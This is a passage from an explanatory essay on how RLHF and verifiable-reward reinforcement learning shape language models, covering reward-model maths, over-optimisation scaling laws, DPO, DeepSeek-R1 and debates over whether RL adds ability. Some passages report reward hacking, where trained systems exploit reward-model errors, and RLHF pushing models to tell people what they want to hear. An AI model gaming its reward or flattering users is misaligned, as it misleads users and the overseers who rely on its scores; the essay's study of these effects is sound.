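4. On 31,000 prompts without human labels, the fine-tuned model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to raise its scores.

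The reward model is also a predictor, but it predicts people's choices instead of their words. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

where r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If y₁ has a reward one point higher, it is 73%, and at three points it is 95%. Fitting the reward model means minimising the cross-entropy loss on the choices people made. Only differences between rewards matter, as with chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts the result.

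### What maximising the reward does to a model

Write π₀ for the model before reinforcement learning and π for the model being trained. Training tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β D(π ‖ π₀)

where the average is over the answers π writes, D is the KL divergence (here with natural logarithms), and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Ouyang and colleagues included this penalty because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a model that moves too far can exploit its errors.

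If π could take any probabilities at all, the optimum would be

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β D(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

Suppose a model gives three possible answers to a prompt, and β is 0.5.

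| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward / β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 403.4 | 0.72 |

Answer C goes from one in a hundred to nearly three in four. Lowering the temperature would have made it even rarer.

In theory, RLHF can only change how often a model gives answers it could already give, because an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because language models give every token at least a tiny probability. At the optimum, an answer with a probability of one in a billion would rise to about 50% if its reward were 10.4 points above that of every other answer.

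Real training would probably never find that answer because, like filtering with a verifier, it can use only answers the model writes. But the model changes as it trains, so it can produce answers the original wouldn't have written in the same number of tries. Once it favours a somewhat better kind of answer, it starts to produce variations that the original almost never wrote.

Rewards for one prompt also affect the answers to others, because the same parameters produce them all. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could already do such tasks with more careful prompting, so the training extended the tendency to follow instructions to other languages rather than adding a new skill.

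### From writing to judging

The human-ceiling claim is about how well people write, but RLHF depends on how well they judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method designed partly for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long, which took less than an hour. Few people could specify the force to apply at each joint, but almost anyone can see which clip looks more like a backflip. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model scored the rest.

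Ibarz, Leike and colleagues compared this kind of training with imitation in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They combined human demonstrations of nine video games with comparisons between clips, and withheld the games' scores. Their systems beat a system trained by imitation in seven games and played better than humans in two. People can therefore train a system to outperform them without writing down a measure of success, at least when progress is easy to see.

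*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). The model also outperformed much larger models trained only to imitate summaries. But the references were a modest standard. On news articles, which the model had not trained on, its summaries were not quite as good as the human ones.

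InstructGPT extended this to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers made. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The small model almost certainly stored less knowledge than one over 100 times its size, but it followed people's instructions better. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. RLHF also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, although mixing ordinary next-token training back in reversed much of the drop. A large increase in how often people prefer a model's answers is therefore weak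 evidence that the model has become more capable.

### GPT-4 before and after

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of many exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, but scores on individual exams moved in both directions.

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
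| GRE quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT maths | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP art history | 72.5% | 66.2% |

The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) cites a larger drop, from 90% to 77% in microeconomics. Some of these changes may be noise, because exams are short. Both GRE scores would fit a 40-question test, on which a ten-point gain would be four more correct answers.

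OpenAI concluded that this training did not substantially change the model's ability. That conclusion is reasonable for multiple-choice exams, where following instructions better does little to help a model choose the right letter. The report notes that the two models are hard to compare fairly on written answers, because the one given this training follows the instructions better.

RLHF can also distort a model's probabilities without changing which answer it prefers. The prediction loss rewards calibration, meaning that answers given a 60% probability should be right about 60% of the time. Maximising a reward gives no such incentive. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 60% to one answer and 40% to another, and the reward model scores the likelier answer one point higher. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy gives that answer 92%, though it is still right only 60% of the time.

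*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a temperature correction. Both measures come from the same model after RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate RLHF's effect. But it suggests that the model retained information about its own uncertainty that its token probabilities didn't express well.

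### When the judges are wrong

Combining the Bradley–Terry formula with the optimum shows what happens when judges disagree. If a share s of them prefers y₁ to y₂, then

new odds of y₁ over y₂ = old odds × [s / (1 − s)]^(1/β)

Suppose a model gives a right answer and a wrong one equally often, and 60% of judges prefer the right one. With β at 0.1, training raises the odds of the right answer to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98% of the time. The model is then much more reliable than a typical judge, for the same reason that chess models at a low temperature outplayed the people they learned from. But if 60% of judges prefer the wrong answer because it sounds more confident, the model gives that answer 98% of the time.

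RLHF can cancel out the mistakes of individual judges, but not those that most of them share. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time on mostly everyday requests. On a research-level proof, they might agree more often and still be wrong. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, in which the question is raised of whether quantum mechanics matched people's preferences about the nature of reality, reviewers seem to prefer longer answers to shorter ones with the same information, and RLHF can lead models to tell people what they want to hear.

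Judges may do better if they assess difficult work in parts. In an OpenAI project that the essay describes, people graded each step of a model's mathematical reasoning, and the team trained a reward model on those grades. The resulting language model did better at maths than an earlier version rewarded for correct final answers. Grading each step may let people check a solution they couldn't have found, but they still have to be able to follow the steps.

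Small shared preferences also reduce variety. Suppose a model tells ten jokes equally often. Judges like nine of them equally, and 60% prefer the tenth to any of the others. The favourite's share rises from 10% to 86% with β at 0.1, but only to 20% with β at 0.5. The other nine remain as common as one another, so at the optimum the model loses variety only where the rewards differ.

Real training may narrow the range of answers more than the optimum does. The objective measures divergence over the model's own answers, so it penalizes the model only slightly for dropping an answer altogether. If the optimum gives an answer 10% of the time and the model never gives it, but keeps the others in proportion, the divergence is only 0.11. The pretraining loss would be infinite in the same case.

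### Exploiting the reward model

The calculations above assume that the reward model represents the judges exactly. A real reward model has errors, and training can lead the system to exploit them. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they fitted a reward model only to comparisons from the start of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons as the system improved helped prevent this.

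In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage from over-optimising against a reward model grows. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against these smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by "best of n", generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

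The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model went on rising. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, the gold reward R followed these curves:

- best of n: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. For best of n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

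Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave little benefit. A stronger penalty on divergence had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not give a higher gold reward at the same divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

A recent study asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they prove that

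average gain in reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is well above log(pM), more optimisation can't raise this bound, and more data raises it slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

The researchers tested the theory with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. The highest gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), as predicted, though for the smallest reward model they couldn't statistically distinguish this from growth with log M. The proof assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, whereas a real reward model can learn general features of good answers. The experiments also used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a language model.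 Still, the results suggest that collecting more comparisons of the same kind soon yields only small gains.

### Models as judges

Developers can also replace the human judges with language models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as The New Atlantis describes it, people write a list of principles, and a model criticises and revises its own answers according to principles chosen at random. Developers train the model on the revisions. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model chooses between answers in place of a person.

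According to Lambert, AI models became reliable judges when they reached GPT-4's level. He reports that preference data from models works about as well as human data in academic studies, but that leading laboratories still regard their human data as a competitive advantage. People still have to create the tests and establish the correct answers.

An AI judge trained on the same text as the model can still help by using more computation to check an answer than the model used to write it, but it will reward any misconception they share. AI feedback has produced results comparable to human feedback on ordinary tasks, but this is little evidence that AI judges can assess expert work that most people can't.

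### When reinforcement learning beats fitting preferences directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimum to express the reward as β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves a loss that trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits models trained this way, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

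DPO is simpler, but training on fresh samples scored by a reward model usually works better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why, given that by the data-processing inequality neither the reward model nor the fresh samples can add information about people's preferences. The paper proves that both methods produce the same model if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and language model can represent the same set of rewards.

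In practice, the two methods gave different results. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser for both methods. One version learned directly from the comparisons. For the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the model trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o, as judge, favoured the second version, whose advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data varied. A round of the second method also improved a model that had already learned directly from the same comparisons.

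Swamy and colleagues think reinforcement learning with a reward model works better than fitting the language model directly to the comparisons because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule for good summaries from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only for models that do well by that rule. Direct fitting has to learn how to write good summaries from the comparisons alone. One result that supports this explanation is that a reward model much smaller than the language model was about as good at choosing the best summary as one of the same size. Nearly tripling the training data with new posts labelled by the reward model hardly helped, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from the number of samples.

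If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. When the researchers limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much easier, the extra round of training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They also replaced the judge with a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written summary. A judge would need to know the human summary to calculate this score, and a model that knew that summary could copy it. The extra round brought no improvement in this test.

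Both results fit the explanation, but other causes are possible. Two-word summaries may leave any method little room for improvement. In the word-overlap test, the reward model may have been poor because it had no access to the human summaries of new posts, and training against a poor reward model would fail even if the explanation were wrong. The study covered only summarisation. Swamy and colleagues say only that their explanation has the least evidence against it.

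If the explanation holds, the advantage should be larger on tasks that require long-range planning. Swamy and colleagues expect this but did not test it.

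## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds ability or brings out what prediction had learned

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with test suites. A verifier scores each answer, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Developers therefore don't need a reward model to estimate what people would prefer. Researchers agree that RLVR raises scores in maths and programming, but they disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or only becomes more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

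### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that learned to reason from rewards without any fine-tuning on worked solutions. The team suspected that human examples might limit the ways of reasoning a model would try. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it as follows:

1. A prompt told the model to write out its reasoning first and then its answer.
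2. The model made 16 attempts at each question.
3. A program checked each final answer against a key, or ran the model's code on test cases. It also rewarded the model for using the required format.
4. An algorithm called GRPO compared the 16 attempts with one another and adjusted the model to favour the better ones.

GRPO gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

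Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its weight is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. STaR, by contrast, trained only on correct attempts.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for high school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's score. Choosing its most common answer over many attempts raised this to 86.7%.

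The team filtered out training text that shared ten-token sequences with test questions, but this would miss paraphrases. Leaked questions still can't explain most of the gain, because the follow-up model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 75% of the AIME 2025 problems, which came out after it was trained.

The model's answers grew to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Part of the increase in length came from the team doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

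*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power can unlock. The team's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters suggest that the base model matters. Those models repeated themselves as their answers got longer, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve.

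### Solving more problems or the same ones more often

A higher score on single attempts can't distinguish new ability from better reliability, because either would raise it. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. To estimate this, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

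pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong.

A base model might solve each of the two problems on a test 5% of the time. After training, it might solve one 90% of the time and never solve the other.

| Tries (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
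| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model's success rate on the first try is nine times the base model's, but the base model does better when each gets at least 14 tries. Training has made the model more reliable on one problem and less reliable on the other.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossing in real models. They tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on maths, as well as models trained for programming and for maths problems with pictures. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one try, but the base models generally caught up after tens or hundreds of tries. On a maths test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 tries.

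In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

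Between training steps 150 and 450, first-try accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. Most of the later improvement was therefore specific to the training problems, and the model became less able to solve new problems when given many tries. The choice of algorithm made some difference. Of the six compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model on new problems at 256 tries.

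The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of these.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's answers probabilities per token at least as high as those it gave its own typical answers. This suggests that training had not introduced an unfamiliar way of reasoning, but they checked only two problems.

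Some researchers suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks struggles to add ability because the space of possible texts is hard to explore. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but a Go player chooses among at most a few hundred moves at a time, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, often thousands of times per answer. Random text would almost never earn a reward, so reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to produce plausible attempts. Pretraining also keeps those attempts close to what the model has already learned, and most departures from it produce nonsense that earns no reward.

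### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that a base model may reach some correct answers by faulty reasoning. This matters more as the number of tries grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries.

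A stricter proposed measure counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems, even when both were given many tries. But a language model judged the reasoning, and it may have been more likely to accept the trained model's solutions because they were tidier.

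Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They also removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. The programming results are better evidence for their view, because the base models overtook the trained ones there too, and code that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

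However, one of their two examples of correct reasoning by the base model contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. Subtracting the second result from the first gives 1,119 either way, which leads to the correct answer of 73. The method is sound, so the solution may still count as evidence that the base model knew how to solve the problem, but it also shows that a check can easily miss faulty reasoning when the final answer is right.

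### Training for longer and on harder problems

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that more RLVR training can help a model solve new problems, which shouldn't happen if RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep its answers varied, they penalised divergence from a reference model and periodically replaced it with a recent version of the model being trained.

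The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed on every attempt. It improved most where the starting model had been weakest, but on some maths tests it did worse than the starting model when both were given many tries. This pattern could explain part of the disagreement with Yue's group, whose maths tests covered the kind of problem that Qwen models were already good at. However, the starting model had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was far from a pure predictor.

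Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary RLVR does so little for the hardest problems. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and GRPO gives every attempt a weight of zero. With G independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

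The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 56% for a problem the model solves 5% of the time, but only 1.6% for one it solves 0.1% of the time. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the problems it finds hardest.

Their remedy starts by sampling 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems just within or just beyond the model's reach. A teacher model writes solutions to a few of these, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on those solutions before applying ordinary RLVR. They repeated this three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Summed over the five models, the base versions left 538 problems unsolved, and the trained versions solved 226 of these.

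This is good evidence that RLVR can be part of a process that extends what a model can solve, but it does not show that reward alone was responsible. Each round added 20 to 43 teacher-written solutions, and the study did not compare the method with fine-tuning on those solutions alone. Some of the 226 may be due to luck, since a model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 256 tries. The trained models also failed on 38 problems that their base models had solved.

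The test conditions may also have lowered the starting models' scores. One of them, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first try and 16.7% within 256 tries. In DeepSeek's own tests, an earlier model of similar size and origin solved 55.5% on the first try. A length limit may have cut off many answers, in which case the models might have improved partly by learning to finish within it.

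The results for ordinary RLVR also varied more than Yue's findings would suggest. On the three tests, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 by 5 to 24 points and lowered Llama's by 10 to 18. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a 10-point change is three problems.

### When reliability becomes ability

The dispute partly depends on how many tries should count. Yue's group acknowledges that, with enough tries, even a program that picks tokens at random would write every correct solution. They chose limits of up to 1,024 tries because sampling that many answers is feasible. But a user who can't check the answers gets little benefit from a model that is right once in 256 tries.

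On long tasks, better reliability can amount to a new ability. A model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time completes the proof about once in a million tries. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it completes the proof about 12% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that the base model would almost certainly not solve in 256 tries.

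RLVR can then build on this, because the model now sometimes gets a reward on 20-step proofs. As with RLHF, the theoretical optimum only changes the probabilities of answers the base model could already give, but those changes can be so large that this limit doesn't matter in practice. Competition problems with solutions of a few hundred tokens are a poor test of whether such large changes occur, because the base models could already solve many of them by repeated sampling.

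### Similar gains from sampling differently

If prediction had already taught the model to solve these problems, the model should be able to give better answers without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power, which makes likely answers even more likely. Lowering the temperature does this only one token at a time.

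Sampling at a low temperature can favour different answers from squaring the probabilities of complete answers. Suppose a model begins its solution with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. After A it has six equally likely ways to continue, so each complete answer has a probability of 10%. After B it always continues in the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the model begins with A 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers instead makes it begin with B 73% of the time, because this method favours first steps that leave few likely ways to finish.

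No program can list every possible answer, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the change. On tests of maths, programming and science, this brought base models close to the single-try accuracy of versions trained with GRPO, and sometimes above it, with more varied answers. The method needed no verifier or further training, but it used much more computation per answer.

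This is strong evidence that the base models had already learned most of what they needed for those tests. It doesn't explain gains on problems where the base model's most likely answers are wrong, because this method, like sampling at a low temperature, makes those wrong answers more common.

### Methods that training text rarely shows

A model can learn a method from prediction and still almost never use it, because the objective rewards it for using the method only as often as people write it out. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies this with Malach's task of deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even. The task is easy to learn from text that shows the running result but very hard to learn from answers alone.

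The researchers trained models on a mixture of the two in which few examples showed the steps. If 1% of the examples show the steps, a model that matches the text writes them 1% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it is right 50.5% of the time. Training on more of the same mixture doesn't change how often it writes the steps. Lowering the temperature makes it guess even more often.

Rewarding correct answers changes this quickly. Answers that include the steps are always right and guesses are right half the time, so each round of keeping only the correct answers doubles the odds that an answer includes the steps. After ten rounds, the model writes the steps 91% of the time and is right 96% of the time.

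The paper proves that, for a simplified model, next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning learns the task efficiently unless the share of worked examples in the training data shrinks exponentially as the input gets longer. In that case, the model almost never writes out the steps, so there is nothing to reward. The researchers found similar effects when they trained Llama models on mixtures of short and long solutions to maths problems.

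This may also explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer. Web text contains many bare answers and relatively few solutions that include checks and corrections. If those solutions are correct more often, training will favour them even though length itself isn't rewarded. On this account, the model had already learned how to reason through next-token prediction, and reinforcement learning taught it when to do so. But a model that writes longer solutions can also attempt problems that were previously out of reach, so reinforcement learning does more than bring out an old skill.

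### What the base models had already read

Neither side can draw conclusions about pure predictors from these experiments, because the base models were often trained on text generated by other models. DeepSeek says that it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. However, it found that some web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from those models.

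In Yue's tests, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many tries the two were given. Text from a stronger model can therefore add abilities that RLVR did not add in the same tests. So even if RLVR stays within the base model's limits, those limits may exceed what human text alone can teach.

To reduce this problem, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 updates, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and 18.1% of the AIME 2025 problems. The version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions solved 7.9% and 4.6%. The model's release date makes it unlikely that copying reasoning models explains the gain, but it may have learned from ordinary chatbots, which had been writing maths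 solutions for nearly two years by then.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were correct. Its score on the maths test MATH-500 rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been capable of much better than its starting score.

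The researchers traced part of the gain to this model's habit of writing computer code while solving maths problems. Its answers were more accurate when they included code, even though it couldn't run the code. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards. They think this happens because GRPO limits how far each update can change a token's probability, which can favour tokens that are already likely and so make a common habit more common, whatever the reward.

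Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards, and some got worse. OLMo 2 is useful here because its developers published its training data. The comparison shows that we can't determine how much models learn from RLVR by experimenting on Qwen models alone. This affects both sides, because Yue's group and Karan and Du relied heavily on Qwen.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of open datasets that included several styles of maths solution. Reinforcement learning usually made one style dominate and the others nearly disappear, which supports the view that it amplifies what pretraining taught. Because much of this data was written by models, the experiment shows where the styles came from but doesn't show what human text alone can teach.

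*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a more positive result from artificial problems, for which the researchers controlled which operations the model had seen and how many steps it had to combine. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were slightly too hard for the model to solve reliably. The model then learned to solve longer combinations of familiar operations. This fits the account of the zero weights in GRPO, and it is better evidence of new ability than the experiments on Qwen because the researchers knew what was in the training data.

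The STaR experiment, which used natural language, avoids most of the confound because its model, GPT-J, came out before chatbot-written solutions were common on the web. But GPT-J was tiny by current standards, so its gains are weak evidence of what RLVR could do with a large model trained only on human text.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people know. A system trained on the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained on thoughts from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To find out that a theory is wrong, a system has to make predictions, act on them and see what happens.

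They want systems to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, such as exam scores, energy use or measurements of a material. People could choose which results matter, but unlike in RLHF, their opinion of a plan would not decide its reward.

AlphaProof, an example from mathematics, writes proofs in a formal language so that a program can check every step. It began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. The checker can approve a proof that no one has thought of, so its feedback is not limited to the human level.

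The argument convincingly explains where corrections to shared human errors could come from, but it depends on a reliable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people on any task that a verifier can assess well, and describes tasks such as writing as an open problem. The team avoided reward models for reasoning because the system learned to exploit them. Physical experiments give reliable results but can take days each, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero made millions of attempts at problems that a computer could check almost instantly.

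Yue and colleagues see the same opportunity despite their negative results. In the RLVR they studied, the model writes one answer and receives one score. They suggest a model that acts repeatedly and revises its approach based on the results might encounter situations absent from its training text, which could lead it to new ways of reasoning.

Sutskever is more doubtful about how far such training carries over to other tasks. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second to have the better career. He thought models resemble the first because developers create large amounts of training similar to the tests they want the models to do well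 on. This would explain why a model with excellent scores can fix one bug, introduce another and then bring back the first.

DeepSeek's results partly fit this pattern. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, but only R1 went through large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. R1's rating in programming competitions was 2029, compared with 1134 for V3. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs from real software projects, R1 solved 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for V3. DeepSeek attributes the small gain to slow tests, which kept it from applying much reinforcement learning to software engineering. That explanation suggests that more such training would help, but it also means that practice on competition problems was not enough by itself to produce a large gain in software engineering.

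Some gains extended to tasks that had no verifier in training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on problems in areas such as maths, programming and logic, but it scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 20.1% for its base model. The training problems could hardly have taught it those facts, so it probably became better at recalling or reporting what it had learned from prediction. However, its score on a test of following detailed instructions fell from 58.6% to 46.6%.

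## Models trained only on human text as a simpler test case

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that if a map defined by polynomials changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another such map can undo it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) cites the counterexample as a sign of how quickly AI is starting to contribute to open problems.

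This is evidence against a human ceiling for leading models, but it is weak evidence about next-token prediction. Developers publish little about the training mixes of such models, so the ability could have come from human papers, model-written solutions or rewards. Developers' accounts may not separate the causes either. When Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small in November 2026, it credited the gains to a combination of more efficient pretraining and a large reinforcement learning run, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

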